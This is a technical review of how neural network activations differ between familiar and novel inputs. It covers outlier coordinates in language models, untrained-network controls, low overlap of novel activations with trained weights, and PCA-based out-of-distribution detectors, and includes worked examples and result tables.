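In many language models, a few coordinates have extreme values for most inputs. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for these coordinates in the last layers of eight models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages and ranked the absolute values of all coordinates across all passages. A coordinate counted as an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1%. Each model had 4 to 38 outliers among its 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates.

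In five of the models, the outliers favoured common tokens (words or parts of words). Setting Pythia-12b's 36 outliers to zero reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers act like a constant term in favour of words such as "the", and that the other coordinates outweigh this term when the context requires a different word.

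Outliers distort centred measures only if they vary a lot from input to input. A coordinate that always equalled 50 would dominate an uncentred analysis but contribute nothing to a centred one. Macocco and colleagues do not report what share of the variance the outliers account for.

The participation ratio can change greatly if a few high-variance coordinates vary less on novel inputs. Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, ten with a standard deviation of 30 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. Its participation ratio is 21. If the standard deviation of those ten halves on novel inputs and nothing else changes, the ratio rises to 79. High-variance coordinates can also distort estimates based on neighbouring points. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) notes that multiplying one coordinate by a large factor reduces the measured intrinsic dimension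 to one, although the true dimension is higher.

Constant outliers raise single-input concentration because they increase the share of every activation's squared length that is in its largest coordinates. If the outliers were smaller for novel inputs, concentration would fall even if the other coordinates stayed the same.

A single token can have a similar effect when researchers measure the spread of the tokens within one prompt. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied the marker that many models place at the start of a text. In the middle layers, the activation for this marker can be hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others. If its squared length is *M* and the squared lengths of all the other activations add up to *R*, their theorem implies that the first direction accounts for at least

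*M* / (*M* + *R*)

of the uncentred total. They confirmed the cause by removing part of the first layer's contribution to the marker in LLaMA3 8B. The entropy of the spectrum then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

This share depends on prompt length. If the marker's activation is 100 times as long as each other token's, and perpendicular to them, the first direction accounts for 99% of the total with 99 other tokens but only half with 9,999. Longer prompts would appear to use more directions even if no activation changed in length. Centring doesn't solve the problem, because one token far from all the rest still contributes most of the variance. Researchers can leave out the marker and match prompt lengths, or take one token from each prompt, as Chun and colleagues do with the last token of each sentence.

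Researchers can report results with and without outlier coordinates. They should identify the outliers on familiar inputs and remove the same coordinates from both sets. This tests whether a few coordinates produce the gap, but the loss of accuracy in Pythia-12b is a reason not to ignore those coordinates.

### The untrained-network control

Even a network with random weights transforms its inputs, and it may change the spread of two data sets by different amounts. *InTrain* uses the participation ratios of untrained networks to rank architectures, which only makes sense if architecture affects those ratios. *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Regression* (2024) found that dimensionality decreased with depth in random networks, while in trained ones it stayed roughly the same until a peak in the last layer. This is only indirect evidence about spread, because the paper's measure of dimensionality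 depends on how a prediction target is distributed over a layer's components.

Other patterns do require training. Ansuini and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, found that the estimated intrinsic dimension rises and then falls across the layers of trained image classifiers. They did not find this pattern in untrained networks, or in networks trained on images with random labels. The random-label networks are a useful second control because they were also trained, but had no general rule to learn.

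An untrained network can have a model's weights from before training, or new random weights that match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a combination of a few learned directions, to the trained and untrained models. In many settings, the autoencoders explained a similar share of the variance for trained and untrained models.

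The models with matched random weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model at initialization did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the overall size of the weights. Comparing the trained model with its initial version captures every change that training made, while comparing it with matched random weights shows what the learned pattern adds beyond each matrix's mean and variance.

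Comparing a trained network with only one untrained network is not enough, because the result can depend on the untrained network's random start. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares small trained networks with untrained ones on the same inputs, using three random starts for each architecture. It measures the size of a simplicial complex, a structure of points, lines, triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. For one architecture, five of the twelve untrained complexes were larger than the trained complex for the same inputs, and sizes varied strongly between starts. A researcher who used a single start could have concluded either that training enlarged the complex or that it shrank it, depending on the start.

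Comparison with an untrained network also can't remove artefacts that develop during training. Pythia-12b had one outlier coordinate after 500 training steps but 38 after 4,000. The extreme activations that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied appeared after about 1,000 steps in two smaller Pythia models. Researchers need to test for outliers separately, because any gap that outliers produce between novel and familiar text will be absent from the untrained network and will look like a general effect of training on the representation.

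### A controlled comparison

A study of an image classifier could use 100 test images from each of ten familiar classes and ten new classes, all from the same collection of photographs. The researchers would measure the spread of the pixels and then of the activations at several layers chosen in advance, centring each set on its own average. They would repeat the measurements in untrained networks of the same architecture. Layer widths must match too, since *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* found that the dimension measured by PCA grows in proportion to layer width.

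The study should also vary novelty in graded steps. Rotating every image by the same angle would work well because it moves the pixels around but barely changes their spread, and it keeps the number of images and classes the same. If the spread of the representations fell steadily as the angle increased in trained networks but not in untrained ones, differences between the data sets could hardly explain it.

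The researchers would need several trained networks as well. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight small language models that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training data. The participation ratio of the early layers was between 98 and 107 in the five successful runs, and between 30 and 46 in the three runs that ended with clearly worse predictions. Researchers should therefore exclude failed runs based on performance, before looking at any measure of spread.

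In each network, dividing the spread of the novel set by that of the familiar set gives the relative gap. Dividing the trained network's ratio by the untrained network's ratio then shows what training added. The participation ratios from the start of this section might have the following control:

| Network | Familiar inputs | Novel inputs | Novel ÷ familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |
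| Untrained | 30 | 15 | 0.5 |

Dividing the trained network's novel-to-familiar ratio by the untrained network's gives 1, so training did not change the relative gap. It increased the spread of both sets by a third. If the untrained network had given 30 for both sets, the result would be 0.5, and training would have halved the relative spread of the novel set. If it had given 30 for the familiar set and 10 for the novel set, the result would be 1.5, and training would have made the novel set relatively wider, even though it was still only half as wide as the familiar set.

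Subtraction would give a different answer. The gap in the table is 20 in the trained network and 15 in the untrained one, which seems to show that training added 5 to the gap. Ratios are more suitable if training tends to multiply the spread of every data set by a similar factor. Because that is an assumption, researchers should report all four values.

The ratio of ratios does not cancel sampling bias either. Suppose the true values are 400 and 200 in the trained network and 30 and 15 in the untrained one, so the correct result is again 1. With 100 inputs per set, the measured values would be about 80 and 67 in the trained network and about 23 and 13 in the untrained one. The ratio of ratios would be about 1.5, because the bias shrinks the ratio between the two sets much more in the network whose activations occupy more directions. Even when every set has the same number of inputs, the comparison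 needs larger samples or the correction by Chun and colleagues.

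## Why trained weights pass on less of a novel input

Between 2022 and 2024, several papers on image classifiers proposed that training makes each layer respond strongly to only a few directions. In this account, familiar activations lie mostly along those directions and novel ones do not, so the layer passes on less of a novel activation. Some of the papers also suggest that novel inputs end up in fewer directions, but this does not follow from their lower overlap with the weights.

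### A layer that keeps two coordinates

Suppose a layer's weight matrix passes on the first two of four coordinates and sets the other two to zero. A familiar activation of (3, 2, 0.1, 0.1) has a squared length of 13.02, of which the layer keeps 13, or 99.8%. A novel activation of (1, 0.5, 3, 2) has a squared length of 14.25, of which the layer keeps 1.25, or about 9%. The novel activation was slightly longer than the familiar one before the layer, but afterward its length is 1.12, compared with 3.61 for the familiar one.

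A second layer that kept the same two coordinates would remove nothing more, because (1, 0.5, 0, 0) already lies within them. The novel activation keeps shrinking only if, at each later layer, it lies mostly outside the directions that layer responds to. Suppose the next three layers each halve the length of the novel activation and preserve the length of the familiar one. The novel activation's length then falls to 0.14, while the familiar one's stays at 3.61.

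Most layers also add a bias, a list of numbers that is the same for every input. A bias of length 1 is just over a quarter as long as the familiar signal but seven times as long as the novel one. The output for a novel input then depends mainly on the bias, so different novel inputs produce nearly the same output.

### How training could produce such layers

A layer with weights *W* and bias *b* turns an activation *h* into *Wh* + *b*. For one training input, the gradient of the loss with respect to *W* is

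*δh*ᵀ,

where *δ* is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of *h*, so gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that occur in the training activations. If the third and fourth coordinates stay near zero throughout training, the weights that read them stay near their random starting values.

Weight decay then gradually removes those leftover weights by multiplying all weights by a number slightly below one at each step. Uematsu and colleagues trained their networks for up to 1,200 passes through the data. With their settings, weight decay alone would shrink the weights in a completely unused direction by a factor of more than 100,000.

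Neural collapse has a similar effect at the end of a classifier. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) explains that the class averages become equally spaced and the final weights align with them. In a fully collapsed ten-class network, these weights therefore respond only to the nine directions that the averages span.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis describes the same process in terms of individual features in the last layer. Under this hypothesis, a classifier's scores indicate novelty mainly because familiar features are absent.

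In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images from those six classes had an average of about ten features with an activation above 1, while images from the other four classes had an average of six.

A second experiment tested whether the missing features described the object or its background. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight classes of objects and held out seven. They blurred the object in each known image and recorded which features weakened. They then took the novel image with the lowest top class score and broke down how far that score fell below the average for known images. Features that blurring weakens, and that normally raise the class score, accounted for 6.23 of the shortfall of about 7.5. Across all 857 novel images, these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score. But in the novel images that scored as most familiar,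 these features were more active than in the average known image.

These results are good evidence that familiar features respond more weakly to new objects, but weaker evidence that novel activations use fewer features. The number of features above a fixed threshold also depends on the length of the activation vector. For example, if ten features each have an activation of 1.5, halving them all reduces the number above 1 from ten to zero, even though the same ten features are still active in the same proportions.

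### Shrinking signals and constant predictions

Kang and colleagues extended the idea from the last layer to the whole network. They started from the observation that a network's predictions tend to approach a constant as inputs become more novel. This constant is close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, it is the proportion of each class in the training data.

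The experiments covered eight data sets, with five training runs for each model. The novel inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches, clip art, skin images from other countries, blurred faces, new subclasses of known classes, and product reviews by new customers. The trend was fairly consistent across convolutional networks and transformers and across three loss functions. It also appeared on three tasks where the models were trained without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause.

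Some of the networks predicted both a value and its uncertainty, and their predicted uncertainty grew as the inputs became more novel. This fits the optimal constant solution, which has high uncertainty, better than it fits the explanation that novel inputs simply produce smaller outputs.

The evidence from the product reviews is weaker. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the model classified wrongly. Wrong predictions tend to be less confident than right ones, so they would probably be closer to the constant even if the reviews were not novel.

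To find the cause, Kang and colleagues measured activations inside a four-layer network for MNIST digits and a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10. At each layer, they divided the average squared length of *Wh* for novel inputs by the same average for training-like inputs. In the later layers, this ratio fell as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, and it fell more in deeper layers. They plot the ratios but don't state the values in the text.

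They also measured each activation's overlap with the top singular vectors of the next weight matrix, the directions that matrix amplifies most. This overlap fell as the inputs became more novel. The same trends appeared in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. Small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither also showed these trends.

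Finally, Kang and colleagues replaced the input to one of the last layers with zero, so that only the biases and other constants determined the output. The output was close to the optimal constant solution. Little of a novel input's signal gets through the network, so the output is close to this default prediction.

This default can be useful. In one task, a network predicted rewards, which were 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming a class without looking at the image earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier.

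### Inputs whose signals grow

Kang and colleagues also found two exceptions. They altered MNIST digits slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss, a standard way to make adversarial examples. These images had larger activations than the originals at every layer, and the predictions moved away from the constant. Kang and colleagues suggest that the alteration aligns the activations more closely with the weights.

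The other exception was a network that predicts age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces made the activations at one internal layer shorter, but impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels to extreme values, made them longer and raised the predicted ages. The network may have learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles, in which case the noise would have resembled a strong familiar feature.

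Both exceptions fit the proposed mechanism, which depends on how well an input aligns with the weights, not on whether it is novel. But they also show that a high novelty score is not enough to predict shrinkage. Another difficult case is new classes that resemble training classes, which networks tend to misclassify as familiar.

### What the theorem establishes

Kang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for a simplified network without biases. Each layer uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The network is trained to separate two classes, using gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and its inputs have length at most 1. The argument assumes that the network classifies every training example correctly by a set margin, that a smaller network could do so too, and that training finds the solution with the smallest weights.

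Under these conditions, earlier results imply that the weight matrices of a deep, wide network have low rank. The theorem then states that every layer has one special direction. If novel activations at some layer have an average length of at most *ε* along its special direction, the average size of the network's output is at most about

*C*₀(*ε* + *C*₂^(−1/*L*) √((*L* + 1)/*L*)),

where *L* is the number of layers and *C*₀ and *C*₂ are constants.

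As printed, this bound does not show that the output is small. The second term in the brackets approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, whatever the value of *C*₂, so the bound approaches *C*₀(*ε* + 1). But the assumptions already limit the output to *C*₀ for every input, because each layer stretches an activation by a factor of at most *C*₀^(1/*L*) and the inputs have length at most 1. The bound is therefore no lower for a novel activation with no component along the special direction than for a familiar one.

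The proof discards a term that would have tightened the bound, but restoring it is not enough. The theorem requires weight matrices with a stable rank close to 1, and the proof's inequality only brings the stable rank down to about 2 in very deep networks, because it relies on a construction with two active neurons per layer. The argument gives a reason to expect low-rank weights, but the evidence that novel activations lie mostly outside the directions those weights pass on comes from the measurements.

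If the network's final layer has a bias, which sets the default prediction, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias matches the optimal constant solution only if the two classes occur in the same proportions among these examples as in the whole training set.

### The transition layer

Uematsu and colleagues asked where in a network the difference between familiar and novel inputs arises. They trained four architectures with 13 to 34 layers on CIFAR-10, each from ten random starts. The novel images came from CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 other classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and MNIST.

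The stable rank of the weight matrices rose through the early layers and then dropped sharply. The stable rank of the training activations' covariance matrix dropped at almost the same layer. Uematsu and colleagues call the layer where this happens the transition layer and located it by eye, usually just after the last pooling step that shrinks the image grid. The covariance matrix's stable rank can fall even when variance spreads out, but that explanation is less likely here because the weights' stable rank dropped at nearly the same point.

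They then tested whether overlap with the weights distinguishes novel images. In the 13-layer network, they took the activation entering one of the last layers and measured what share of its length lay in the directions to which the weights respond most strongly. They discarded directions with a response below about 1% of the maximum. A random novel image had a smaller share than a random familiar one with the following probabilities, where 0.5 is chance:

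| Directions included | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong directions only | 0.901 | 0.960 | 0.978 |
| All directions | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

This is strong evidence for low overlap in these networks. It also shows why researchers must exclude the weak directions. A weight matrix can have a high rank but pass on almost nothing along many of its directions, and including those directions hides the difference.

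### Similarity, noise and uneven predictions

Three further tests examined what happens to novel inputs around the transition. One used centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Layers after the transition arranged both familiar and novel images in much the same way. Across the transition, the similarity changed more abruptly for CIFAR-100 images than for CIFAR-10 images. Uematsu and colleagues conclude that the transition discards most of what distinguishes one novel image from another. Their result is consistent with that, but a layer could also rearrange the images abruptly without losing information.

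In another test, they added random noise to the activations at one layer, with a length equal to 10% of each activation's length. They measured the change at a later layer relative to the activation there. Noise added before the transition had much more effect after it for novel images than for familiar ones. When both layers were on the same side of the transition, the effect differed little between novel and familiar images.

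This result depends on low overlap. In the four-coordinate example, noise of this size changes the layer's output by about 0.5% of its squared length for the familiar activation and 5.7% for the novel one. The layer passes on the same proportion of the noise in both cases, but a much smaller proportion of the novel signal than of the familiar one.

The last test concerned predictions. Uematsu and colleagues calculated the share of images that a network assigned to each of the ten classes, and divided the standard deviation of these shares by their average. This coefficient of variation is 0 if every class receives a tenth of the images and 3 if one class receives them all. For the 13-layer network, the results were:

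| Images | Coefficient of variation | Equivalent to an even split among |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.01 | 10 classes |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.52 | about 8 classes |
| SVHN | 1.32 | between 3 and 4 classes |
| MNIST | 1.54 | about 3 classes |

Uematsu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to what the images in a novel set have in common. Differences between digits matter little for classifying CIFAR-10 images, so a network trained on CIFAR-10 mostly removes them. But every MNIST image contains a digit, which moves the set's average activation away from the origin. After the transition, this shared average dominates and pushes most images towards the same few classes.

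This differs from Kang and colleagues' account, in which the network's biases dominate. If only the biases mattered, the network would assign nearly every novel image to the same class and the coefficient would be close to 3. But uneven predictions can occur without any loss of information, because MNIST digits resemble each other and there is no reason to expect them to match ten classes of animals and vehicles equally often.

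The pattern was also weaker with more classes. Networks trained on SVHN or MNIST, which have ten classes each, behaved much like those trained on CIFAR-10. In networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the stable rank of the weights did not reach the 100 that Uematsu and colleagues expected, the block of similar late layers was not visible, and detection depended heavily on the layer. Uematsu and colleagues suggest that these networks were too small to compress so many classes. The trend that Kang and colleagues found in an ImageNet model with 200 classes shows that low overlap can persist with more classes, but it does not show how strong the effect is.

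### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer work supports low overlap better than it supports general shrinkage. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), which studies how networks forget earlier tasks, gives formal evidence that familiar and novel activations become perpendicular. It also analyses the role of weight decay. The COSTARR detector by Rabinowitz and colleagues, which requires the activations both before and after the final weights, offers indirect support.

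The clearest evidence against general shrinkage comes from *Mahalanobis++* (2025), which compared activation lengths in a range of ImageNet models. Natural photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes tended to have longer activations than ImageNet images. Some other test images, meant to be easy to recognise as novel, had fairly short activations in most models.

A long activation can still have low overlap with the next weight matrix, as the novel activation in the four-coordinate example does. But if the signal shrank at every layer, novel natural photographs should have short activations by the end of the network. So shrinkage may be more typical of rotated, noisy or artificial images than of new objects in ordinary photographs. The type of model probably matters too, since Dietterich and Guyer report shorter activations for natural photographs of held-out CIFAR-10 classes.

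When the activations of novel inputs do shrink, a detector can fail to flag those inputs. *Mahalanobis++* describes an experiment that rescaled the activations of novel images. When the activations were half their original length, a detector based on distance from the class averages classified all the images as familiar.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers and outputs restricted to probabilities all make a network more likely to revert to a constant output, and that a network without these features, predicting a number from a few input variables, will produce ever more extreme outputs. Restricting outputs to probabilities does not guarantee reversion. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every pixel by ten multiplies every class score by ten, which moves the predicted probability of the top class towards 1, while the overlap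 at each layer stays the same. The theorem by Kang and colleagues excludes this case by limiting the length of the inputs.

### Why shrinkage is not narrowing

If a weight matrix has rank 2, its outputs span at most two independent directions. This limit applies equally to familiar and novel inputs, so low-rank weights alone can't explain a difference in spread between them. Shrinking all activations by the same factor can't explain the difference either, because spread doesn't depend on their length.

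Low overlap can even occur together with greater spread. Suppose the layer that keeps two of four coordinates receives two sets of activations, each with an average of zero and uncorrelated coordinates:

| Set | Variances before the layer | Share of variance passed on | Participation ratio after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9, 1, 0, 0 | 100% | 1.22 |
| Novel | 1, 1, 9, 4 | 13% | 2.00 |

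The layer removes most of the novel variation, but what remains is more evenly spread than the familiar variation. If the novel variances were 1, 0, 9 and 4 instead, only one direction would remain and the novel set would be narrower than the familiar one. Which set is narrower depends on how the novel inputs vary within the directions the layer keeps, and this can't be determined from their overlap with those directions.

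Shrinkage can change the spread indirectly, through the biases and the ReLU function that follow the weights. Suppose four neurons each receive a signal of +2 or −2 for familiar inputs and +0.5 or −0.5 for novel ones, with the signs independent and equally likely. Both sets have a participation ratio of 4 at this point. After the biases and ReLU, the ratios are:

| Biases of the four neurons | Familiar set | Novel set |
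|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2.44 | 2.00 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 3.71 | 4.00 |

In the second row, the novel signals are too weak to overcome the negative biases, so two neurons output zero for every novel input. Shrinkage can therefore reduce the number of directions. But in the last row the novel inputs occupy more directions than the familiar ones, because the negative familiar signals push two neurons below zero, where ReLU sets their output to zero. Predicting the effect of shrinkage in a real network requires knowing its biases.

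A dominant shared average does not reduce spread either, because centring removes it and the remaining differences can still vary in many directions.

Uematsu and colleagues computed their covariance matrices from training data, so they did not measure the spread of novel sets in the usual way. They came closer in an appendix, where, for each pair of layers, they combined two centred matrices of similarities between the images in a set and computed the stable rank of the result. In the deeper layers, the stable rank was larger for CIFAR-10 images than for CIFAR-100 images.

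When both layers in the pair are the same, this quantity depends only on the set's own spectrum and equals

Σλ⁴ / λ₁⁴.

Because this measure uses the fourth powers of the variances, it depends almost entirely on the largest ones. Of the two spectra used earlier to compare measures, it gives 1.38 for (4, 3, 2, 1) and 1.00 for a variance of 6 followed by eight of 0.5, although the first varies in four directions and the second in nine.

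The appendix result therefore suggests that the largest variance is more dominant among the novel images, but it is weak evidence of how many directions they use. The measure also favors the familiar images, because the network was trained to separate their ten classes but not the 100 classes of the novel set. Separating ten classes can produce up to nine large variances of similar size. Repeating the measurement within single familiar classes would show whether the difference remains without that separation.

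## How novel inputs look in the principal components of training data

Most evidence on how novel activations overlap with the training subspace comes from detectors that score an input by how much of its activation lies outside that subspace. These detectors often detect novel inputs successfully, so novel activations often extend outside the subspace. But the activations of some novel inputs stay inside it, and the scores do not measure how many directions a set of novel inputs uses.

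### The reconstruction error

The researcher first runs the training data through the network, records the activations at one layer, fits PCA to them and keeps the first *k* components as the columns of a matrix *V*. For a new activation *h*, the next step is to subtract the training average *μ* and project the rest onto those components. This gives the point in the subspace closest to *h*. The score is the distance between the two:

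‖(*h* − *μ*) − *VV*ᵀ(*h* − *μ*)‖.

The vector inside the bars is the residual, and its length is the reconstruction error.

Take a layer with three coordinates, a training average of (2, 1, 1), and two components, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For a novel activation of (5, 0, 3), subtracting the average leaves (3, −1, 2). The dot products with the components are 1 and 2, so the closest point in the subspace is

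(2, 1, 1) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.6, 1.8, 3).

The residual is (2.4, −1.8, 0) and the reconstruction error is 3. For a familiar activation of (5.4, 4.7, 3), the closest point is (5, 5, 3) and the error is 0.5.

The error depends on an activation's distance from the average as well as its direction. If the novel activation were a sixth as far from the average, in the same direction, its error would also be 0.5. The subspace would still contain only 36% of its squared distance from the average, compared with 99% for the familiar activation. So novel inputs can have a low error despite low overlap with the subspace if their activations are close to the average.

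Dividing by the total length removes this dependence. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) use such a ratio, but for gradients, which describe how the network's output would change if its weights changed. Their detector fits PCA to the average gradients of the classes. It then subtracts the overall average from a new input's gradient and divides the length of the part inside the PCA subspace by the total length. They also prove that an input is novel if its activation at a layer extends at all outside the directions that training-like activations occupy, provided the layer's output changes continuously around the input. An input whose activation stays inside those directions can still be novel.

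In practice, researchers have to estimate the directions from a sample, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the true covariance matrix has *C* nonzero eigenvalues, the smallest of them *λ*, and the estimated matrix is off by at most *ε*. The theorem then guarantees that an input is novel only if the share of its activation's squared length in the top *C* estimated directions is below

1 − 2*ε* / (*λ* − *ε*).

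If *ε* is a tenth of *λ*, this threshold is 0.78. If *ε* is a third of *λ*, the threshold is zero and the theorem cannot identify any input as novel.

### How few components the training data need

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) examined three layers of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. In the layer nearest the output, 29 of 512 components explained 99.5% of the variance of the training activations. In the other two layers, explaining that much variance took nearly all the components. The table also gives the probability that a random novel image had a larger reconstruction error than a random familiar one. The novel images were house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of scenes (LSUN).

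| Layer | Coordinates | Components for 99.5% of variance | SVHN, ordinary PCA | SVHN, kernel PCA | LSUN, ordinary PCA | LSUN, kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | 512 | 29 | 0.967 | 0.939 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| Middle | 256 | 239 | 0.485 | 0.924 | 0.652 | 0.870 |
| Furthest from the output | 512 | 463 | 0.772 | 0.985 | 0.953 | 0.990 |

Near the output, the training data vary very little along most directions, and novel images extend into those directions. In the middle layer, 239 components leave only 17 directions outside the subspace, and ordinary PCA did no better than chance at detecting the house numbers. The number of components does not fully explain this, because the layer furthest from the output also needed most of its components, and the scenes were still detected well there. The detectors may also have kept a different number of components, because Ndiour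 and colleagues tuned that number on a separate set of novel images. *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* (2022) repeats these results and adds that they fitted a separate subspace to each class.

They attribute the failures of ordinary PCA to curvature. If the training activations lie on a circle, PCA keeps the plane that contains it. A novel activation at the centre of the circle has a reconstruction error of zero, although no training activation is nearby. Kernel PCA applies a non-linear function to the activations before fitting PCA. For example, the function can add the squared distance from the centre as a third coordinate. That coordinate is 1 for every point on a circle of radius 1 and 0 for the centre, so the novel activation now has an error of 1.

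### Combining the residual with class scores

Detectors for networks trained on ImageNet often combine the residual with the classifier's scores for the known classes. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), an influential example, multiplies the size of the residual by a constant and treats the result as the score of an extra class for novel images. The constant makes the extra class's average score on the training images equal to the average top score among the known classes.

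If the average error on training images is 3 and the average top score is 12, the constant is 4. A new image with an error of 5 then gets a score of 20 for the extra class. If its top score among the original classes is 12 and its other scores are negligible, the extra class receives more than 99.9% of the probability.

In one ImageNet network, the probability that ViM ranked a novel image above a familiar one averaged 0.909 across four novel sets, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method. The residual alone worked well on photographs of textures but less well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Wang and colleagues suggest that it did less well there because the residual does not reflect which class an image resembles, which matters when the differences between classes are subtle.

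They also tested NuSA, an earlier score that measures overlap with the final weights. NuSA reached 0.955 on the textures, and the residual did better on both the textures and iNaturalist. So in this network, the training subspace separated novel from familiar images better than the weights did. The comparison isn't exact, because only NuSA divides by the activation's length.

ViM keeps many more components than the 29 in the CIFAR-10 network. *In or Out?* (2023) lists ViM's settings as 1,000 components for layers with at least 2,048 coordinates and 512 for layers with 768 to 2,047. ViM also measures activations from the point where the class scores are zero instead of from the training average, so its leading directions can partly reflect where the training average lies relative to that point.

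### Explained variance of novel images

Detectors score one input at a time, but researchers can also measure how much of a whole set's variance lies along each training component. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this for familiar and novel images in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They plotted the shares of variance along the first 80 training components and along 80 components of the complement, which consists of all directions perpendicular to the training subspace. They report that the variance of familiar images is concentrated in the leading components, while novel images have more of their variance in the complement.

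These curves are weak evidence because Huang and colleagues don't give the values or name the images used to produce them. Their detection experiments used photographs of skin diseases. They also used ImageNet, with scenes, plants and animals, and textures as the novel sets.

Their detector applies a random linear change to the part of an activation in the complement and measures how far the activation moves. This distance is proportional to the length of that part, so the detector is a variant of the residual score. For a version without the random change, they report a 0.9977 probability of ranking a novel and a familiar image correctly, but also that it misclassifies 42% of one group when it classifies 95% of the other correctly. These results cannot both be right, because that error rate limits the probability to at most 0.979.

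### Novel images that the residual misses

*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* suggests that ordinary PCA performs poorly near the output because no linear subspace separates novel inputs from training-like ones well. It tests two alternatives, CoP and CoRP. CoP divides each activation vector by its length before PCA. CoRP does the same division, then applies thousands of random cosine functions before PCA to approximate a kernel based on distance. The table gives the results for a 50-layer ImageNet network, along with those for the energy score, which uses only the class scores.

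| Novel images | CoP | CoRP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.834 | 0.893 | 0.900 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.799 | 0.837 | 0.859 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.738 | 0.789 | 0.829 |
| Textures | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.860 |

CoP scores an activation by its direction, not its length, so the score is close to a measure of overlap. Any improvement over ordinary PCA could therefore come from removing length rather than from handling curvature. The difference between CoP and CoRP is better evidence of curvature. CoRP did better than CoP by 0.04 to 0.06 on three of the sets, but no better on textures.

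The residual is also a much stronger sign of novelty for textures than for scenes, perhaps partly because of the test images. Wang and colleagues warn that many images in the usual selections from SUN and Places are indistinguishable from ImageNet images, and that it is easier to design a score that happens to suit a narrow set such as the textures.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a property that can change while an input stays in the training subspace. They trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks or colour charts, then tested 40 detectors on photographs that had them. Most detectors found red marks, which resemble the lesions, more easily than black, green or purple ones. For the marks unlike the lesions, the probability of a correct ranking fell by an average of 7.1 percentage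 points for detectors that use hidden activations, and by 1.5 points for those that use the output or the layer just before it. Most detectors also did worse on digitally recoloured charts when the colours were unlike the lesions, so other differences between the photographs probably don't fully explain the effect.

The colour of ink marks also affected the residual score. In pill classifiers, the score detected marks with a probability of 0.861 when their colour resembled the pill's and 0.690 when it did not. For metal nuts, the figures were 0.783 and 0.709. These two tests were small, with 18 and 16 marked images.

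To find the cause, Anthony and colleagues fitted PCA to the training activations in an early layer of the skin-lesion classifier and tested how well each component distinguished ink marks of similar and dissimilar colours. Components with more variance in the training data tended to distinguish the colours better (rank correlation 0.47). A residual score ignores the leading components, and the Mahalanobis distance gives them little weight, so an unusual colour can have little effect on either score. This explains why black ink might be no easier to detect than red ink, but not why black ink is harder to detect.

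Anthony and colleagues use the term "nuisance subspace" for the high-variance directions along which such marks can vary. Before applying the detectors, they removed the five components most sensitive to colour, which they had chosen using the colour charts. When they tested this on the ink marks, the gap narrowed for several detectors. But identifying the components requires novel images sorted by colour.

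### Detection inside the subspace

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, give more general evidence that novelty can be detected inside the training subspace. They projected activations onto the leading training components, which removes the residual, and then applied other detectors. In convolutional networks, the projection improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons and with three other activation-based scores in 70–80% of comparisons. If most of the useful information about novelty had been in the residual, removing it should have made these detectors worse.

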